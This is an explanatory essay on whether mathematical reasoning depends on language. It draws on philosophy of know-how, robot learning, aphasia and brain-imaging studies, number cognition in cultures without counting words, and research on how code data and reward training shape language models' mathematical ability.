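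The dispute over the regress continues. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that Stanley's later answer to Ryle, in which automatic mechanisms apply the facts, cannot account for skilful action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects to the whole debate. Her puppy has learned to sit on command, so it knows how to sit and knows that it should, but she sees no reason to credit it with two kinds of knowledge. In her view, Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a special sense, to reject the idea that intelligent action requires consulting truths.

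The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares a practical form of knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can carry out. On her account, instructions that are enough for one system may be useless to another. "Multiply 23 by 4, then add 7" is enough for anyone who can multiply and add, but "Steer to match the rate at which you are tipping" doesn't help beginners, who can't yet judge that rate or steer to match it. So even if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how to cycle is knowing a fact, a text might not be able to pass that knowledge on.

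### Logic needs know-how too

A person can also know all the relevant facts and still fail at logic. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a conversation about a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, his notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. Somebody still has to draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles writes down.

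Ryle concluded from this story that knowing a rule of inference means being able to carry out an operation, not having an extra piece of information. In Hilbert's definition of proof, for example, the rule that allows a line $A_i$ to follow from $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$ is not itself a line of the proof, and a person or a program has to apply it. One reply is that anyone who accepts "if P then Q" and P but never concludes Q has not understood the word "if". But then understanding "if" depends partly on what a person is disposed to do, which is close to Ryle's view.

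The contrast between mathematics and cycling therefore cannot be one between facts and skills, and Polanyi did not think it was. He held that all knowledge rests on a tacit process, and his examples included diagnosing illness and identifying insects. *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith, 2024) uses Polanyi to argue that AI models will fail at science because scientific judgement, like the pure mathematician's search for structure, depends on know-how that nobody can turn into rules. The new proofs from language models are strong evidence against that prediction.

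Smith overlooks that text can display a skill without describing it. He mentions that English speakers pronounce "th" differently in "this" and "thing", though few could state the rule. Language models have similarly learned many grammar rules from sentences that follow the rules without stating them. A page of algebra likewise contains many correct inferences, whether or not it names the rules behind them.

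What a language model learns from text can count as tacit knowledge on one definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's account, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it but a single internal process produces all the behaviour the rule covers. For example, a model that completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use one process for them all. To tell which, researchers can alter the model and see what changes. In an experiment that Budding discusses, they altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to other wordings, and the model's directions to the tower now passed the Brandenburg Gate. Budding regards this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge,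 and grants that some philosophers would not call it knowledge at all. Davies's notion also differs from Polanyi's, since it involves no awareness and no body. But the experiment shows that a model trained on text can acquire more than a list of statements.

### Where the contrast holds

A better reason to separate proof from cycling is that writing down a valid proof proves the theorem, while writing "I leaned left and steered into the turn" only describes a ride. A model that learns from text therefore sees vast numbers of actual calculations and proofs, but no actual rides. This difference concerns the source sense of "language task" and leaves open how a model calculates. It is also limited, because a published proof is the end of a search and rarely includes the false starts and mental pictures that Hadamard described.

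Cycling also needs responses within fractions of a second. A stationary bicycle falls over like an upside-down pendulum. For small angles, the lean grows according to

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{h}\,\theta$$

so once it is under way it doubles about every $0.69\sqrt{h/g}$ seconds. If the centre of mass is 1 metre up, that is 0.22 seconds. Doyle gives the minimum human reaction time as about 200 milliseconds, so a rider can only just keep up, though a moving bicycle helps by steering itself. A mathematician can leave a proof for a week and find the premises unchanged.

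Speed, however, depends on the body or machine as much as on the task. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who suggests that a robot with faster reactions than ours might ride by Polanyi's formula, which would make cycling "not quite so tacit after all". The article objects that a robot's success would not change what human riders know or can say. That is a fair point about human knowledge, but Collins's example still suggests that the task itself could be done by following explicit rules.

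People also write down very little of what a rider feels. Doyle's sensors recorded lean and steering angles throughout a ride, and no cycling manual contains a similar record. Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, as summarised by the University of Chicago Press: things people could describe if they made the effort; things their bodies can do, such as balancing; and things that belong to a society, such as the rules of a language. Cycling in traffic requires social knowledge as well as balance, and text is a far better source for the first than for the second.

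Text-based tests have difficulty measuring what text leaves out. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that a researcher who wants to test a text-only model has to put the task into words. If the task can be put into words, a model could in principle learn it from words, though perhaps differently from how humans do. A model that correctly predicts in writing that a rock will break a vase may know only how people write about rocks and vases. Robots provide a more direct test, because a robot will fall over if it has learned only how people write about balance.

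### What language training gives a robot

Google DeepMind's RT-2, released in 2023, began as a model trained on images and text from the web. Its developers then trained it on recordings of robot arms in an office kitchen, with each movement written as a short string of numbers, so that the model could produce movements in the same way as words. In situations absent from the robot recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for an earlier model without the web training. It could pick out a rock as a makeshift hammer, although no recording had shown this. The web training let it use the recorded movements on a wider range of objects, but did not give it any new movements.

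In Eureka, a system from Nvidia and several universities, GPT-4 wrote reward code, which scores a robot's attempts at a task. A separate network practised in a simulator to raise its score, and GPT-4 revised the code after seeing the results. GPT-4's reward code beat code by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. GPT-4 provided a good description of success, but the network learned to spin the pen by practising in the simulator.

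Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics compared these two contributions more directly. Researchers asked models that had not trained on robot movements to control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code, with ready-made commands for seeing objects and moving the grippers. The general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 27% of the tasks on average, and a version with extra training in spatial reasoning completed 53%. So a model can do a fair amount without movement data if someone has supplied the basic movements, much as Pavese's account suggests. For harder tasks, such as folding an origami fox or packing a lunch box, the researchers trained a model on between 2,000 and 5,000 human demonstrations of each task. It then succeeded in 79% of attempts on average.

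The company Physical Intelligence tested how different kinds of training data affected its π0.5 model, also from 2025. The model learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, plus recordings of other robots and material from the web. It could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. When the researchers left out the web material, the robot became worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of object by name, but its performance on the household tasks changed little. When they left out the recordings of other robots, it became worse at the household tasks.

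Robot designers also have to deal with the difference in speed between interpreting a scene and controlling movement. Helix, a 2025 system from the robot maker Figure, combines two networks trained on about 500 hours of demonstrations by human operators. The larger one, also trained on images and language, interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. The other, which is much smaller, turns that output into movements of the robot's upper body 200 times a second. The large network alone would be too slow for the corrections that balance requires.

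Machines have learned to balance a bicycle without language. In 1998 the Danish researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle. The program received the angles of the handlebars and the frame and how fast they were changing, and it could turn the handlebars or shift the rider's weight. The RAI Institute in Massachusetts has since applied reinforcement learning to a real riderless bicycle, the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, which it demonstrated in 2025. The robot practised in simulation, and it can ride, balance on the spot and jump onto a table without a gyroscope to hold it upright. A neural network can therefore learn to cycle, given the right kind of practice.

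### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly developed and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

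The first part of the paradox has become more striking now that language models help to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed for generations to prove. The second part has weakened, since robots can now do some housework in unfamiliar homes, but they are still far less versatile than a small child. Smith cites Gary Marcus's list of things that Marcus expected AI to be unable to do by the end of 2025, which included learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails and babysitting in an unfamiliar home. A trail rider must read the ground ahead and choose a path as well as balance.

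The success of language models suggests that robots may lag because they have less training data, an explanation that depends less on evolution. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. π0.5's 400 hours of household recordings come to less than 17 days. If the shortage of data is the main obstacle, robots should do best where a simulator can supply plenty of practice, and bicycle riding fits that prediction. A bicycle's motion follows a few well-understood equations, so a program can simulate thousands of practice rides with little computation. Cloth and food are much harder to simulate accurately, and developers still rely on people to demonstrate how to handle them.

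## Do people need language to reason?

Some people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still play chess, solve sudoku puzzles and manage their family's finances, according to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*. These cases and brain scans of healthy adults are evidence about how people reason, so they bear on the mechanism and medium senses of "language task". Evidence about how people learn, which bears on the source sense, comes largely from people who grew up without words for exact numbers.

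### Logic and the language network

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use the language network for logic. They scanned 29 adults with functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen to track brain activity, and separately tested two men with severe aphasia. They first located each scanned person's language network by comparing brain responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. Each reasoning task had a demanding version and an easier one. If people reason with the language network, it should respond more to the demanding version.

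In the induction task, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule. For example, given [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1] and [8, 6] → [6, 8], they should turn [5, 9, 2] into [2, 9, 5]. Other rules removed repeated numbers or added 2 to each number. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to two more lists, so they no longer had to work it out.

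In the deduction task, participants judged whether the conclusions of short verbal arguments followed from their premises. The easy arguments were based on modus ponens and the hard ones on modus tollens. For example, given the premise "If the block is large, then it is not yellow", an easy argument concluded from "The block is large" that it is not yellow, and a hard one concluded from "The block is yellow" that it is not large. Half of the arguments used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag". In another task, participants looked at four geometric patterns and picked the odd one out. They could solve the easy sets at a glance, but the hard ones required them to guess a rule and eliminate options.

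| Task | Comparison | People scanned | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sentences against made-up words | 29 | 1.55 |
| Number lists | Finding a rule against applying it | 17 | 0.26 |
| Syllogisms | Hard against easy | 23 | −0.04 (not reliable) |
| Patterns | Hard against easy | 17 | 0.15 (not reliable) |

Finding a rule raised activity in the language network, but only about a sixth as much as sentences did. The network responded no more strongly to this task than to made-up words.

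The syllogism results are harder to interpret. Participants had to read the syllogisms, so the language network was active throughout, and comparing hard arguments with easy ones would miss any contribution that language made equally to both. That contribution is probably small, because the network responded about as strongly to syllogisms as to sentences of similar length that contained no logic.

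Kean and colleagues then looked for areas that did respond to reasoning. The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas, on both sides of the brain, that becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to it lowers people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The network responded strongly to rule-finding and to the hard patterns. To the researchers' surprise, it did not respond more to the hard syllogisms than to the easy ones, although participants were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. A search of the whole brain found other frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to the hard syllogisms. So induction and deduction seem to use different brain areas from each other and from language.

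The two men with aphasia, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal language areas. They scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar, and had marked difficulty working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". On a paper version of the number-list task, S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither differed reliably from a comparison group of 40 people of similar age. On a standard test of pattern matrices they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which put both in the top 5% for their ages. They did not attempt the syllogisms, because these are in words. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about pure deduction.

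### Arithmetic, algebra and advanced mathematics

Similar evidence about mathematics goes back further. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) tested three men with severe aphasia on language and arithmetic tasks that seem to need the same sensitivity to structure. For example, swapping the nouns in "The man killed the lion" changes the meaning, just as swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer.

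| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences such as "The man killed the lion" to pictures (guessing gives 50%) | 49% | 32% | 38% |
| Subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Calculations with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2) | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

None of the men could build a new clause in speech or writing. They made 52 errors on problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), but only seven came from ignoring the brackets, which in this example would give 24 instead of 6. They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When S.O., a former university professor, had to keep producing larger numbers without reaching the next whole number, his answers included 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995.

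They do not seem to have calculated in number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time, but he solved 19 out of 20 written problems correctly in each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

These results count against the idea that people translate a calculation into language and then use grammar to solve it. They are weaker evidence against Chomsky's proposal that number and grammar share one operation. As Varley and colleagues point out, the men might have a general mechanism for structure that was still available for arithmetic but no longer for their damaged language system. Alternatively, adults may have separate mechanisms for language and mathematics.

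In *Thought Beyond Language*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012) looked for such a division by scanning the brains of 21 healthy volunteers. They wrote both the language and the algebra problems in English so that reading them would make similar demands. In the language problems, volunteers decided whether two sentences meant the same, such as "Z was paid X by Y" and "It was X that Y paid Z". An algebra problem might pair "X minus Y is greater than Z" with "Z plus Y is smaller than X". As a baseline, the volunteers judged only whether the sentences were grammatical.

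Comparing the meanings of the language sentences raised activity in the language areas above baseline, but comparing the algebra statements did not. Algebra instead raised activity in parietal areas on both sides of the brain that earlier studies had linked to numbers. Difficulty can't explain this difference in the language areas, because the volunteers were slower and less accurate on the algebra. If they had used language to solve it, the language areas should have responded more to algebra than to the easier language problems.

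*Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network* (2022) linked people's performance on algebra to activity in brain areas that process meaning, including parts of the frontal and temporal lobes usually associated with language. This correlation does not show that those areas carry out the algebra, but it suggests that reasoning may be less separate from language for some kinds of problem.

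School algebra is also very different from research mathematics. In a 2016 study, Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated people from other fields. The participants listened to statements about advanced mathematics or general knowledge and judged whether they were true, false or meaningless. For the mathematical statements, the mathematicians used parietal, frontal and lower temporal areas that are mostly outside the language network. Mostly the same areas responded to simple numbers and sums. The finding agrees with what Hadamard's correspondents said about thinking without words, without relying on their introspection.

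In a 2024 *Nature* article, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson drew on research of this kind to argue that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. Many people experience an inner monologue, but Fedorenko says in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026) that it cannot be essential for complex thought, because a fair number of people report having none. She suspects that much of thought resembles small pieces of computer code, an updated version of Fodor's inner language.

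*Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023) found that more complex patterns of sound increased activity in brain areas used for mathematics. It proposes that the brain has several "internal languages" for different kinds of structure.

### Objections to the separation

The patient evidence comes from very few people. Kean and colleagues reply that the cases have to be severe, because someone with milder aphasia might be reasoning with what remains of the language network. A single clear case is also enough to show that an ability can survive without normal language. But the cases overlap, since S.A. in the 2026 paper is almost certainly the same man as S.A. in the 2005 paper. The initials, age and illness match, and Varley is an author of both papers. The scans by Monti and colleagues and the scans of the French mathematicians are therefore useful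 as independent support.

Many people with aphasia also do badly at reasoning or arithmetic. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) studied 104 survivors of strokes in the left side of the brain. Those with worse aphasia were worse at exact number tasks, but not reliably worse at judging which of two clouds of dots was larger. Damage to several language-related areas predicted poor scores on the exact tasks.

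Kean and colleagues argue in response to such findings that a stroke often destroys neighbouring areas together, whatever each area does. That would explain why two abilities often fail together, whereas the idea that reasoning needs language can't easily explain S.A. and G.S. The results also depend on the tests used. Duricy and colleagues averaged four measures of exact number skill, and two of them required people to understand spoken number words, which would lower the scores of people with aphasia even if they could calculate.

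Studies of other patients suggest a limited role for language in arithmetic. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a person with aphasia who could recall few arithmetic facts but was excellent at deriving answers from the facts they did know, as someone might get 6 × 7 from 6 × 6. People may store some multiplication tables as verbal phrases and lose them when they lose language, without losing the ability to calculate. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) reports on 14 people with a form of aphasia that worsens over time. Their number skills were below normal even after the researchers accounted for their language scores, so language loss did not fully explain the problem.

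Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy people by having them repeat words or syllables while they solve a problem. According to *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026), researchers take worse performance as a sign that the problem normally involves language. However, any second task is distracting. In one set of experiments, a verbal task made people worse at reasoning about someone else's false belief, and a non-verbal task did not. But when other researchers matched the two tasks more closely for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive, according to *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us*.

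Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas that control speech, which differ from the language network. Still, some interference results are hard to dismiss. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (2026) notes that speakers of different languages often differ in how they judge colour or motion, but that these differences often disappear when they have to repeat words. People may therefore use language for a task when it is available, even if they could do the task without it.

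A more specific challenge comes from the structure that sentences and calculations share. A brain area often responds less when it processes the same thing twice. Nakai and Okanoya (2018), in *Neural Evidence of Cross-domain Structural Interaction between Language and Arithmetic*, used this effect by showing 20 Japanese students a sentence followed by a calculation, or the reverse. In "the strong bear sleeps" and 3 × 4 + 8, the first two elements belong together. In the Japanese for "the bear deeply sleeps" and 8 + 4 × 3, the last two do. When the structures matched, activity was lower in the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain. The left gyrus contains Broca's area, which researchers have long associated with grammar. Nakai and Okanoya concluded that language and arithmetic use the same system for structure.

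The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The whole-brain search used a lenient statistical threshold, though a separate test of the left inferior frontal gyrus supported the result. Matching structures did not make the students reliably faster or more accurate. The drop in activity also appeared in a part of the gyrus that responded more to arithmetic than to sentences, so it may reflect a general mechanism, outside the language network, for processing structure. That would fit one of Varley and colleagues' two explanations.

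Behavioural experiments have produced mixed results. Several earlier studies found that solving a calculation could influence how people completed a sentence such as "The reporter waited for the musicians of the pop star who…". After a calculation whose last two numbers belonged together, more people wrote about the pop star, the nearer noun. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* (Tooley and Dawkins, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 119 students online and 154 in person, and found no reliable effect. In the in-person group, completions about the nearer noun rose from about 54% to 57% after both kinds of structured calculation, although one kind should have lowered them if the priming effect were present.

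Evidence that language and arithmetic share meanings has also been hard to find. In *Language and Arithmetic*, Ronasi, Fischer and Zimmermann (2018) tested whether phrases such as "everybody except John" make people quicker at subtraction, and found no significant effect in either of two experiments.

### Learning exact numbers

None of this shows that people could have learned to reason without language. Jarrett (2005), in *Words can't explain maths*, points out that S.A. and the other patients learned arithmetic long before their brain damage. Kean and colleagues explicitly leave the question open. They note that one study found signs of reasoning by elimination in infants who could not yet talk, but in other studies children of two and a half failed simple tests of it. The older children may have needed more language, or they may have understood the logic but struggled to keep track of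 the task.

The clearest evidence that language helps people learn mathematics concerns exact numbers. Babies and many animals can tell that one group is much larger than another, but they can't tell 9 objects from 10. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã adults could match the number of objects in a small group but became less accurate as the groups grew beyond two or three.

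Michael Frank and colleagues, including Fedorenko, tested Pirahã adults again in 2008. The adults could match even a fairly long row of objects one for one while they could see it, but they made mistakes when the researchers hid the row or dropped nuts into a can one at a time. So they seem to have understood what it means for two groups to be equal, but to have had no reliable way to remember an exact quantity. The researchers called number words a "cognitive technology", a tool for keeping track of quantities across time and place.

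The Munduruku, also of the Brazilian Amazon, have number words up to about five and use most of them loosely. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that Munduruku speakers could compare and add large groups of dots approximately, about as well as French speakers. But when some dots left a container and the speakers had to say exactly how many remained, their accuracy fell as the starting number rose. They could therefore do approximate arithmetic without words for the quantities, but apparently needed such words for exact arithmetic.

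A possible explanation is that the Pirahã and Munduruku had little need to count. But in 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found that four deaf adults in Nicaragua made errors with numbers even though they lived among people who counted and they earned and spent money. These adults had never learned a spoken or signed language, and communicated with their families through their own gestures, known as homesigns. They often held up the wrong number of fingers for groups of more than three, though they were usually close, and they also made errors when matching one group to another. Hearing Nicaraguans without schooling did much better.

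The homesigners lacked a whole conventional language, so their results alone can't show which part of language matters. The Pirahã have a full language but had the same kind of difficulty, which suggests that the difficulty comes from lacking counting words rather than grammar. If so, language contributes a learned sequence of symbols, and people may later use other symbols instead. S.A., for example, calculated well with digits despite his trouble with number words.

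This fits Lupyan and colleagues' argument that language can shape an ability that later works separately from it. Kean and colleagues accept that language can help people learn abstract ideas, but reply that people also learn ideas through vision, and that nobody infers from this that people think with the visual system.

### From brains to language models

Adults seem to reason largely without using the language system, which supports Mahowald and colleagues' warning against inferring good reasoning from fluent writing. The human evidence does not support the argument that a system trained on text cannot learn to reason. The cases of S.A. and G.S. show that reasoning can survive the loss of language, but they are not evidence about what a network could learn from sentences, proofs and calculations.

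Brain scans also cannot show how a model is organised, because brains and models develop so differently. Kean and colleagues ask whether language and logic are separate in the brain because they require different kinds of computation or because of an accident of evolution, and suggest that neural networks could help settle the question. If networks that start with no such division develop one during training, as Han and colleagues' ablations suggest they do, then the explanation based on different kinds of computation becomes more likely.

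"Text" also covers more than what the patients lost. S.A., for example, had severe difficulty with sentences but could still use digits and brackets. Kean and colleagues suggest that natural language is too ambiguous for formal reasoning, and cite studies in which earlier language models did better when they translated problems into logical notation and a theorem-proving program solved them. This argument favors reasoning in precise notation over English, but a model can learn both from text.

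## Does a model's mathematical ability come from reading text?

Developers train language models on English prose, but also on textbooks, worked solutions, forum answers and computer code, many of which mix sentences with symbols. So although arithmetic in a model that has only been pretrained is a language task in the sense that the model learned it from text, the ability may owe more to equations and programs than to English. Some of a reasoning model's ability may also come from later training by reward.

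### Tracing answers to documents

A model trained to predict text could get good at arithmetic by memorising answers that appear on many web pages, such as 7 − 4 = 3, or by learning a procedure from many worked examples, which would also help it solve subtractions it has never seen. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these by tracing models' answers back to the training documents.

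They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for the result of two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the slope of a line, or for the solution of a linear equation.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect:

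$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a document, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error in predicting the document, and $f$ is the log-probability of the answer. $\nabla_\theta$ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. A document scores high if learning from it would shift the weights to make the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how readily the weights move in each direction. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

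Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model's 500 most influential documents, but the answers to only two of the mathematical questions. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The sample did contain many of the mathematical answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, it included documents that gave the result of one of the steps but were not among the 500 most influential.

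The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation instead. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$ and an exam question about the same formula. Such documents were among the top 100 for all 20 of the larger model's slope questions. A document that made the answer to one slope question more probable also tended to do so for the answers to others with different numbers. There was usually no such link between factual questions, or between different kinds of mathematical question. So the models seem to have learned procedures for particular kinds of problem, which is more than memorising answers but less than a general ability to reason.

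The evidence is limited because the 5 million documents were a small sample, which may have missed rare but decisive documents. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they did find were so relevant. The problems were also very easy for current models.

Much of the influential text was not ordinary prose. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings ten times as often as expected by chance, and other sources of code appeared twice as often. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made the models' answers less probable, so we can't tell from tracing alone whether code helps overall.

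### Adding computer code

A better test is to train models on different mixtures of text and code. In *To Code, or Not to Code*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with up to 2.8 billion weights. When the total amount of training data was fixed, models trained on 25% code scored best on reasoning in natural language, 3.4% above a model trained without code. A model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the model trained without it. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best share of code at 15–25%. Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning tests covered skills such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, so their results show that code can help with language, but they don't show where mathematical ability comes from.

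*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) tested arithmetic directly, using models with 374 million weights. Models trained on more code were better at picking the right answer from a list for problems such as 68,824 × 42,716, and the benefit grew with the number of digits. When code replaced English in the training data, the benefit peaked at 40–50% code.

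More code also made the models worse at some language tasks, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. This happened even when every model was trained on the same amount of English and the code was added to that. If arithmetic were a by-product of fluency in English, the two abilities should have improved or declined together. The models were small, though, and the gains in arithmetic were modest.

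In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that training on code can make a model worse at harder mathematics. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated pure programs, stripped of comments, from documents that mix code with explanation. A model trained with the pure programs scored an average of 14.38% lower on mathematics than one trained without them. It did 47% worse on olympiad problems but about equally well on grade-school word problems.

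The total amount of training was fixed, so the model without programs was trained on more of everything else, including mathematics, which may explain part of the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains in earlier studies came partly from mixed documents that those studies had counted as code. But they kept the mixed documents in both of their own training runs, so their comparison does not measure this effect directly.

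In another, more informative experiment, they trained a classifier to distinguish code from other text, then used it to pick out mathematical documents laid out like code, with many symbols and explicit steps. They replaced some of the ordinary mathematical documents with these, keeping the amount of mathematics the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, although scores on grade-school word problems fell by 6.29%.

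*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports that pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, can work as well as real code for training models to reason. Even corrupted code remained competitive if it kept its surface patterns. The benefit therefore seems to come more from clear, regular structure than from having programs that run. English can have such a structure too, so these results do not rule out natural language as a source of mathematical ability, but they suggest that ordinary prose is a poor source of difficult mathematics.

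### Starting with patterns or logic

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained networks on meaningless, non-language sequences generated by simple programs. These included balanced brackets, sorted lists and the successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours.

In one set of experiments, small networks were trained on such sequences and then on arithmetic, with no natural language. One task was to add ten-digit numbers written backwards, so that the network could work out the units first and carry as it went. Networks trained only on the sums got 76.4% of the digits right, while those first trained on the cellular automaton got 91.0%. When the researchers shuffled the most helpful sequences for each task, the benefit disappeared. A network can therefore learn a good deal of arithmetic without any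 English, though these networks were trained on only one task at a time and still made mistakes.

After a short period of such training, larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, could reach the usual prediction error with 55% of the usual amount of web text, but still needed 86% of the usual amount of mathematical text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* that starting with 164 million tokens from cellular automata helped models learn language more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of natural language.

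In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a small model to predict the next line of a formal proof from its premises, earlier lines and goal. They generated the proofs from 247 rules, including modus tollens. They then discarded the parts of the model specific to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The finished model averaged 87.4% on 17 tasks, most of them linguistic, such as handling word forms and reading comprehension. A model trained only on the web text averaged 77.3%.

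This gap may exaggerate the benefit, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training had reached 80%. All the models did about equally well on a standard grammar test, and their errors in predicting text differed by only about 1%.

Still, practice in logic seems to have helped with language, whereas the outgrowth view emphasises the reverse. This does not refute that view, because the larger models in all three studies were later trained on a great deal of text. To test Lupyan and colleagues' prediction that networks without language would struggle with abstract relations, researchers would need capable models that had never been trained on text.

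### Training by reward

Training by reward does not require a model to imitate text. A clear example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. The training then repeated four steps thousands of times:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer.
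2. A program checks each final answer. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average attempts less probable.

The developers also rewarded the model for using the right format. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the comparison in step 3, which divides the difference from the average by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

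$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

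DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% before this training to 71.0% after it, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. According to Nature Asia, the version later published in *Nature* gives a score of 77.9%.

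The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it is unreadable or clear. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added training on selected written solutions and a reward for keeping to one language.

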